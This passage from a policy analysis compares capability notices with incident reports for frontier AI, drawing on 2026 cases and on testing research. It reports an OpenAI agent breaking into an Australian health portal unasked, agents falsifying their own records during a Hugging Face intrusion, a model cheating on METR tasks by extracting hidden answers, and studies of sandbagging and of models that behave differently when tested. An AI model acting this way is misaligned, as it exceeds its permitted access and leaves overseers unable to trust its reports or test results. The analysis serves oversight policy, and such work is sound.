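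European law therefore already requires early notice that a large model exists, and California law requires a delayed account of what large developers have found out about their own models. Neither requires prompt notice of a dangerous ability. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The act does protect employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report such a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. If Heron's danger met the act's definition of catastrophic risk, one of its testers could report it on May 5 with legal protection against retaliation, while the company could lawfully wait until its next summary or the day of release.

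## Which kind of report gives governments time to act

Lead time is how many days before a harm the government is told of the danger. A capability notice can give positive lead time, but an incident report always comes after the harm it describes, by the number of days the company took to discover the event and then report it.

When harm arrives in stages, an incident report can come too late for one stage but in time for the next. In the Heron example, the gang entered the hospital networks on August 12 and locked the records on September 9. If the developer had spotted the gang on August 13 and had 72 hours to report, its report would have been due on August 16, four days after the break-in but 24 days before the lockout. An incident report can help with a later stage of the same attack or with someone else's attack through the same security hole.

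Officials also need time to act on a report. If the hospitals needed two months to replace their vulnerable software, 24 days' warning would let them do little more than disconnect some machines.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI never intended to release the model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its products. The company expected the model to use published statistics, but when the model had trouble finding them, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

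In November, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The table uses Australian time and follows the chronology that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* drew from these messages.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
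| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learn of the breach | 92 |

The notice came 83 days after the breach, a lead time of minus 83 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* dates the breach to June 18 and the notice to September 10, which are 84 days apart, but the breach happened early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in America. It would also be reasonable to count to the day the prime minister's office heard, which gives a lead time of minus 92 days.

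OpenAI took 54 of the 83 days to find the breach and 29 to report it. A 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have moved the email up to August 15, still 57 days after the breach. Better monitoring in June could have saved more time. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the agent's activity and called in staff for an urgent review.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The extra time did not make the report accurate. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, in its public account, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short report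 in mid-August, corrected as the company learned more, would have been no less accurate and arrived four weeks sooner.

No report could have prevented the June breach, but others could have exploited the same flaw until September 15, when Services Australia took the portal offline, five days after OpenAI's email arrived. If OpenAI had sent the email on August 12 and the agency had moved at the same pace, the flaw would have been out of attackers' reach by August 17. A reporting rule could have prevented that 29-day delay.

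Some of the delay after September 10 occurred because OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone there began work on the email. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister in California in early September, so the company had access to people who would have noticed sooner. Australia's AI Safety Institute became involved only on September 19, the day an official in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted it.

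### The Astra warning

OpenAI handled its Astra model differently. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The evidence came from preliminary evaluations "over the past several days" and from outside experts, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and it began releasing the model on September 3.

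The first statement came 27 days before release, and the confirmation came two days before. Requiring notice only for a confirmed threshold would have given officials one or two weekdays, while also requiring it for abilities a developer can't rule out would have given them almost four weeks.

These dates show when the public heard, but the White House may have heard earlier. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release* quotes an official who told Axios that OpenAI had "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official gave no date, but the briefing must have come before the story, so the administration probably had at least 27 days. The remark is about the delay, and it is unclear whether officials saw the test results at the same time.

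The administration later reviewed the model itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would ask government agencies to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before deployment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman then confirmed the review had taken place, under the voluntary arrangement that allows up to 30 days of access. It is unclear when the review began, or when other governments learned of the finding. Altman said that working with safety institutes in the US, the UK and other countries would become more important, so some of those governments may have found out from the news.

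The 27 days are only a rough measure of lead time because they end at Astra's release, not at a harm. If nobody ever uses Astra for a serious attack, there is no lead time to calculate. If a criminal uses it for such an attack a year after release, the lead time is more than a year, but officials can use much of it only if they already know what to prepare for.

### How long a warning stays useful

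A warning about one company's model loses value as other models catch up. Open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy, matter most because no company can close a criminal's account or switch the model off. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

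If the lag is counted from a closed model's release, open models would match Astra between early January and early April 2027, five to eight months after OpenAI's first warning. Banks and hospitals that began to prepare in August 2026 would have that long before attackers could run an equally capable model on their own machines. The estimate is crude, because the cyber figure is based on two models and neither figure is specific to Critical-level abilities. An open developer might also withhold the weights of a model that good at hacking.

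A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from becoming available has less time than one that wants to prepare for it. Blocking one company's release has little effect once a competitor sells a model that can do the same, and competitors with closed models may catch up sooner than those with open models.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and explains why officials can't easily recover from a late start. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train, but the finished model can run on just a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

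He also cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, matching a model would take roughly 30 to 75 percent less computation after four months. If a government spent the four months deciding what to do, more developers would be able to build an equivalent model by the time it acted.

Slow incident reporting also uses up this time. Suppose a newly released model breaks into a hospital's computer systems on its first day, and its developer takes as long to find and report the break-in as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. About two-thirds of a four-month lag would pass before officials heard about it.

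### The argument from time

People who favor capability notices can make their case from time alone. The argument needs three premises:

- The first harm from a new ability may be a catastrophe, so governments can't afford to wait and learn from it.
- The developer finds the ability, and tells the government, a usable interval before the harm.
- Somebody can do something in that interval to prevent or reduce the harm.

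If the first harms are small, governments can learn from incident reports and still be ready for the large ones. If a capability and its first harm arrive together, a warning about the capability comes no earlier than an incident report. More time before the harm also doesn't help officials if nobody can use it.

The best reason to fear that the first harm from AI could be catastrophic comes from comparison with other technologies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, as fields where a worst case could kill at least thousands of people within months. A 1975 study for US nuclear regulators estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause 3,000 deaths soon afterward and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. For AI, Ortega, who works at the AI safety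 organization Apollo Research, relies on experts' warnings about engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and loss of control. He concedes that AI systems in early 2025 did not appear to pose such threats.

The AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 did not begin with a catastrophe. Australian officials rated the impact of the Medicare breach as "low", and nobody has reported injuries from the breach at Hugging Face. A critic of advance notice could fairly argue that small accidents like these give governments what they need to prepare for a large one when the danger comes from agents that go astray during tests, since such agents make mistakes often and in many places. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a group building a biological weapon would try to avoid a small accident that gave it away.

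### Finding the ability in time

The premise about the interval is the weakest of the three, because a developer can test too late. Mint reports that on August 1, OpenAI published 249 pages in which Astra solved ten mathematics problems that had been open for at least a decade. The cyber evaluations that led to the warning date from the days just before August 7. Astra had therefore been doing advanced work inside the company before OpenAI told anyone that it might be a very capable hacker. The company may have run earlier cyber tests that it hasn't described. The 27 days of warning are still useful to outsiders, but for risks inside OpenAI, the warning came after the model was already in use.

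The Medicare breach is a harder case for advance notice, since the harm happened during training and evaluation. A notice tied to release would never have been due, because OpenAI didn't plan to release the model. A capability notice would have helped only if OpenAI had tested the model's hacking skills, found them alarming and reported them before setting the model to work on questions about skin medicines. OpenAI instead discovered those skills by reading the logs of the break-in.

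Barnett's analysis implies that even a prompt notice may come too late. Once a company has trained a sufficiently dangerous model, other countries can't verify that it has deleted every copy, so he would have governments limit computation and monitor data centers to prepare to stop such training runs before they start. He acknowledges that this monitoring is less relevant to governments that accept lower assurance and rely mainly on companies' reports. His objection is strong for a model that could build a more dangerous successor on its own. But for a model like Heron, whose developer keeps the weights on guarded servers, officials could still use the months between the test and the release to act.

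Capabilities also grow gradually, but a model crosses a threshold on a single date. Ortega notes that OpenAI's risk ratings for its leading models rose from low to medium within months between 2024 and early 2025, but the models' skills did not jump on the day the label changed. Harm can also come from skills well below any threshold. In another of the June incidents, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. According to IT-Online, it is unclear how far the agency had meant this information to be accessible. Someone with enough patience could have found the key too, and no company would set a threshold for catastrophic hacking low enough to cover this.

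This objection has limited force against a notice about large attacks. If an attack on a power grid requires abilities at the Critical level, a model has to acquire them first, however slowly, so a threshold set slightly below that level still gives a warning. But if a less capable model could carry out the attack with help from skilled criminals, the warning might come after the attack.

### What officials can do with the time

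Some warnings contain too little detail for anyone to act on. OpenAI's email to Services Australia concerned one flaw in one server, and the agency still needed five days to take the portal offline. Officials learned from OpenAI's August statement about Astra that a model might find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, but not which systems or flaws. A hospital administrator who read it could update software, check backups and ask for a larger security budget, but these steps were already advisable before the statement.

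A government with access to the model can do more than one that has only a general warning. It could run Astra against its own networks and repair the flaws the model finds. It could also press the company for stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit reports that Altman described the Astra review as productive, but the White House has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether officials did either.

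Events in June show that a government can act without a catastrophe. On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The order came three days after the launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

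The government did not explain its concern in detail. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any software flaws. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The warning that prompted the directive was therefore apparently closer to a tip that a safeguard had failed than to an incident report or a capability notice.

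In this case, US officials stopped two commercial models within days, which weakens the objection that nobody acts on warnings. They did this under export control law, without a statute written for the purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of those controls.

The government may have acted on poor evidence, though. By Anthropic's account, the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But if the company was right, customers lost access for weeks over an ability they could have bought elsewhere. Anthropic says the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded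 in technical facts". A capability notice with test results would have given officials more of those facts before launch.

US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The US government let the launch go ahead and intervened only when it learned something new. An advance notice can't include a weakness that nobody has found yet, so a government that gets early warning also needs a way to learn about weaknesses found later.

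The suspension was possible because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, thousands of people could have downloaded them before the June 12 directive. For an open model, the time to act ends when the developer publishes the weights, so officials need notice before then to be able to stop the release.

### What incidents reveal

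Incident reports come too late to prevent the harm they describe, but officials can learn from them what went wrong. Few people would have predicted that a model would break into a government portal to answer a question about skin medicines. A test of hacking ability would probably have missed this too, because such tests measure whether a model can break into a system when asked, and this model did so unasked. OpenAI learned from the breach that it had to control the agents' environment as well as measure their skills.

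Investigating one incident can also uncover others. After the July breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach and activity at three other Australian bodies. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents overseas, according to Information Age. Without the report from Hugging Face, Australia might never have learned that its portal was open.

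Ortega's proposal aims to use such lessons to give governments time to act. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain severe threats. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then help contain the incident, get access to the model to investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases the proposal on US practice in aviation and nuclear power, where investigators' findings about one accident lead to changes across the industry.

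Under that definition, an incident report can come before anyone is harmed. Suppose Heron's developer had claimed that the model could not help a person without security expertise to exploit a software flaw, and then found a conversation in which it had done so for a hobbyist testing his own router. The developer would have to report this even though nobody was hurt, perhaps months before the gang tried the same thing. The report would also serve as an advance warning for every other developer whose model has the same weakness. But Ortega limits the scheme to publicly released systems, which leaves a large gap. He says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and the Medicare breach is a good reason to require it.

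The events of May and June 2026 suggest that early reports of small incidents could help prevent later ones. Under the FRONTIER Act or H.R. 9477, a report on the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff saw in late May could have been due by early June, roughly two weeks before another agent entered the Medicare portal. Officials might not have acted on it, and the agents in May were working on different tasks. But OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives its agents stored copies of web pages. If someone had insisted on these changes in early June, the agent looking for figures on skin medicines would probably never have reached the portal.

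## Which kind of report is easier to verify

Officials can use an early warning only if they can trust it. Suppose Heron's developer tells the Commerce Department in May that the model can break into well-defended networks. Officials would want to know whether this is true and whether the notice accurately describes the tests and safeguards. They would also want to know why other developers sent no notice. Those companies might have harmless models, might not have tested for dangerous capabilities, or might have found some and not reported them.

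An incident report raises the same questions of whether the event happened, whether the account of it is accurate, and whether the absence of a report means that nothing happened. The less an official has to rely on the company for the answers, the easier the report is to verify.

### Whether a model has reached a threshold

If Heron breaks into a replica network, it clearly has that ability, and an outsider with access to the same version of the model can rerun the test later to confirm the result. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the testers may not have drawn out what the model can do, a problem researchers call *under-elicitation*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks where a model acts as an agent, how testers set up the model affected results much more than which version they tested. A company could therefore accurately report that a model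 failed a poor test, and an outsider who reran the test the same way would also underestimate the model.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

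Models sometimes notice that they are in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found signs of this in the visible reasoning of 19 percent of hazardous trials in which the model responded once, and 6 percent of those in which it kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the trials where it suspected a test and 39 percent of its other trials. The evidence is mixed on whether suspicion causes the safer behavior. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models covertly misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found at most small effects.

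A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it tends to do than for tests of what it can do. If Heron suspects a test and breaks into the network anyway, it has still shown that it can. But if it behaves well because it suspects a test, officials learn little about how it will behave after release.

### When a test runs out of range

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different results. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. The suite has more than 100 tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

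GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
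| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a law required developers to give notice of a time horizon above 24 hours, the requirement would apply under two of the scoring methods but not under METR's usual one. An official would need to know the scoring method to interpret the number. The right method also depends on the danger. Counting an exploit as a failure makes sense when testing whether a model can write software, but less sense when testing whether it can hack.

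METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The model was beyond the range of METR's own test, so METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### The novice trial

Some thresholds, such as the one Anthropic set for known biological weapons, concern what people can do with a model's help. The most direct test is to have novices do laboratory work and see whether those with AI do better.

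*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

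The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant in the full sample. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

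Suppose a law required notice for any model that doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial's best estimate is below a factor of two, but the range includes two. Notice would be required if the law covered abilities that a developer can't rule out, but not if it covered only thresholds that a model has definitely reached. Officials could therefore agree on the trial's results and still disagree about whether notice was due.

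The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by November 2026. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents when they asked for help assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models or more skilled users might do better.

A test on a computer can give a different answer from the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The study and the laboratory trial used some of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological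 and nuclear.) The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether a novice could make a virus, because digital tasks don't involve handling cells and equipment. A company free to choose its test could report whichever answer it preferred.

Developers already base decisions on weaker trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its new model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than the open model Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant and was affected by one outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help and used the study as one input in assessing the risk of release. But a trial this small could miss a real effect, so its result doesn't show that there was none.

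### Whether an incident happened

In the Heron example, the attack on the hospitals would leave witnesses who don't work for the developer. Hospital staff could say when the records locked, and the hospitals' computer logs would be outside the developer's control. A developer can't keep such an event secret by staying silent. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on its servers before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own agents.

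Officials also need to know that a model was involved, and three things can go wrong:

- **Discovery.** Nobody may notice the event. The gang spends four weeks inside the hospital networks before it locks anything.
- **Attribution.** Investigators may find malicious software without being able to tell which model wrote it, if any did. A gang that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record with the developer.
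- **Causation.** The conversations may survive, but no log records what the gang would have done without Heron. Whether the model "materially contributed" to the harm is a judgment about events that didn't happen.

Other incidents have no outside witnesses. Two of the four events on the state laws' lists, the theft of weights and the deception of a developer, can happen entirely inside the company. Officials would have to rely on the company's logs, which can be unreliable, as when agents falsified some of their own records during the July intrusion. Officials who doubt a capability notice can ask to rerun the test, but they can't check an incident report by repeating the incident.

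An incident report about harm to outsiders is easier to verify than a capability notice. If the incident stayed inside the company, the notice may be easier to verify, provided that officials have access to the model.

An independent investigation can make internal incidents easier to verify. In July, METR proposed questions that outside researchers should answer after an agent violates human intent, and described the access they might need. But even a company that agrees to an investigation can limit what outsiders find. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion covered only the period that OpenAI agreed to.

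### Whether the report is accurate

A capability notice can mislead even if every statement in it is true. "Heron failed 19 of 20 attempts" would mislead readers if the notice didn't mention that testers gave the model only ten minutes per attempt. To check the claim, an official would need the model version, the tools and time it had, the number of attempts, the scoring method and any results the developer left out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning, so METR could check much more than the published scores.

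But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR cautions that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

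The victim of an incident may have evidence that can correct the company's account, but this helps only if someone consults it. Services Australia ran the Medicare portal, so it was at least in a position to check OpenAI's first assurance about credentials, which the company later contradicted. Officials instead repeated the assurance to their minister.

A company can also weaken the evidence before anyone asks for it. Wei and Heim's review of incident reporting in nine industries cites research showing that firms may deliberately keep less documentation when they fear it will be used in a lawsuit. The same fear could lead an AI developer to run fewer tests or record fewer results, which could weaken the evidence for both kinds of report.

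### What silence means

Companies in other industries often fail to report when a rule has a loophole or is vague. In the United States, many state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, because a thief can't read it without the key. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study that found companies also failed to report breaches in which the thief had taken the key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers exploited vague rules too. When US regulators asked for documents about safety defects, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems regulators had raised.

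Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, removes names from the reports and has no power to punish airlines. NASA also runs a railroad scheme built on the same model, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Because AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details, Wei and Heim doubt that they would join as readily as airlines did.

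These cases show that under-reporting happens, but they don't give a rate for AI. Hospital data offers a rough check on whether reports are complete. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 percent caused none. AI incidents might not follow the same proportions, but if a developer reported three serious harms and no near misses, officials would have good reason to ask how it was looking for incidents.

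The public doesn't yet know whether any developer has filed an incident report under California's SB 53. The law keeps individual reports out of public records, and Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to give the Legislature its first summary of reviewed incidents until January 1, 2027.

A summary with no incidents would not mean that nothing happened in 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now considers a mistake. The summary could therefore leave out the year's best-known AI incident even if every company had followed the law.

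SB 53 gives California some other sources of information by letting members of the public report incidents and protecting some employees who speak up. But late amendments narrowed which employees qualify, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Victims can't sue a company for illegally failing to report, because the act gives them no private right of action (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Enforcement is up to the attorney general, who has to learn of a violation before acting on it.

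A lack of capability reports is even harder to interpret than a lack of incident reports. A missed break-in may eventually come to light through a victim, but a missed ability leaves no evidence until someone uses it. Requiring developers to report every test result on a schedule, including negative ones, could help. Officials could then see when a report was missing and treat that as a violation, although a bad test could still miss the ability.

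### How many notices would be false alarms

Even honest companies with good tests would send many notices about harmless models. Suppose developers test 40 models, 4 of which are dangerous, and the test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 3.6 dangerous models and 3.6 harmless ones. Half of the notices would be false, even though the test is right about 90 percent of the models.

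If *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, the share of notices that are false is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*].

The table varies these numbers for the same 40 models. The fractions are averages.

| Case | Dangerous models | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct notices | False notices | Share false | Dangerous models missed |
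|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 90% | 10% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Danger is rarer | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 3.9 | 81% | 0.1 |
| Danger is more common | 12 | 90% | 10% | 10.8 | 2.8 | 21% | 1.2 |
| Fewer harmless models flagged | 4 | 90% | 2% | 3.6 | 0.7 | 17% | 0.4 |
| Developers test carelessly | 4 | 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 64% | 2.0 |
| Notice also due when developers can't rule danger out | 4 | 98% | 40% | 3.9 | 14.4 | 79% | 0.1 |

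The share of warnings that are false is highest when dangerous models are rare, which is also when officials would learn the most from a warning. As more models become dangerous, warnings become more reliable but less surprising.

A notice that has a 50 percent chance of being false can still be worth sending, because it helps officials decide which models to examine. Before the test, each model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Afterward, the chance is 50 percent for a flagged model and about 1 percent for an unflagged one. If officials ran a second, equally good test on the flagged models, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only about 10 percent of the models flagged by both would be harmless. The second test would also wrongly clear some dangerous models, and it would add little if it shared the first one's flaws.

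A broad rule therefore makes sense only if somebody can do the second round of testing. In the table's last case, officials would have to examine about 18 models to find 4 dangerous ones. The Commerce Department's small testing center would struggle to do this well.

False alarms also affect the search for incidents. Suppose a developer's filter screens a million conversations, of which 10 involve real help with a weapon. If the filter catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. Staff have to read all the flagged conversations before anyone can reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Most of the false alarms should be gone by the time the report reaches the government, but the developer's own staff will have decided which conversations to discard.

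### Outside evaluators with a duty to report

Two federal proposals would give outsiders access to a company's models and records and require them to report severe risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license evaluators, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one for ongoing assessment. According to a summary of the bill from Representative Trahan's office, evaluators could see unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that determined a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed on a new finding.

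Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, grew out of its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The bill would give evaluators the same 72 hours, but the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to CNA. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

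Either arrangement could do more than a notice rule alone to check whether a company that reports nothing has something to report. An evaluator with access to Heron could rerun the May test, ask why the developer had never tested another model, and read logs that the company was not required to send anyone. Anthropic has voluntarily begun something similar by giving a METR team "employee-like access".

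The duty to report would be narrow, though. In May, while Heron is unreleased, an evaluator could confirm that it breaks into networks and still conclude that no catastrophe was imminent. If the safeguards then looked adequate at release, the evaluator might have nothing to report until the gang got past them in August. The 72-hour rule would therefore catch emergencies but miss many of the cases that a capability notice is meant to cover. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap by separately requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and the evaluator could check those reports.

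Under the AEGIS draft, developers would pay their evaluators. The fee couldn't depend on the result, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that governments or a common industry fund pay for the work. These measures would do more for independence than the rule on fees, and Congress could add them to either bill. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report each year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

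Outside evaluators would also face the same technical limits as companies. METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol even with good access. Imminent catastrophes should be rare, so the second row of the false-alarm table is a reasonable guide. An evaluator as accurate as the table's hypothetical test would be wrong in about four of every five referrals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken referral could lead to the suspension of a harmless model, so evaluators might wait until they were nearly certain, which would use up the time the duty is supposed to save. A less drastic first step, such as an immediate government retest, would make it easier for them to report early.

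Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator holding a version of Heron without safeguards would be an attractive target. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect such access in proportion to the harm a breach could cause.

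There may not be enough evaluators. Anthropic says a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist, but its framework would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of enactment. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would require outside evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's framework says a government agency would ideally be able to do these evaluations itself, and could eventually replace private evaluators. The federal center that would be the obvious candidate to do so has an annual budget roughly one-seventh of the $71 million or so in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

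## Why laws chose incidents and company frameworks chose capability thresholds

California came close to requiring capability notices. In July 2025, a State Assembly committee added the requirement to the bill that became SB 53, and by early September it had been removed. Records from that summer show who wanted a narrower bill and roughly when the text changed, but not why this requirement was dropped.

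### The veto of SB 1047

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, and most of the duties it set for developers would have applied before any harm occurred. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized the bill's requirements. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance.

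Under that bill, Heron's developer would have had to decide before July 1 whether the safeguards made a release reasonable. If it judged badly and the gang then locked the hospitals' records, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $20 million for a $200 million training run.

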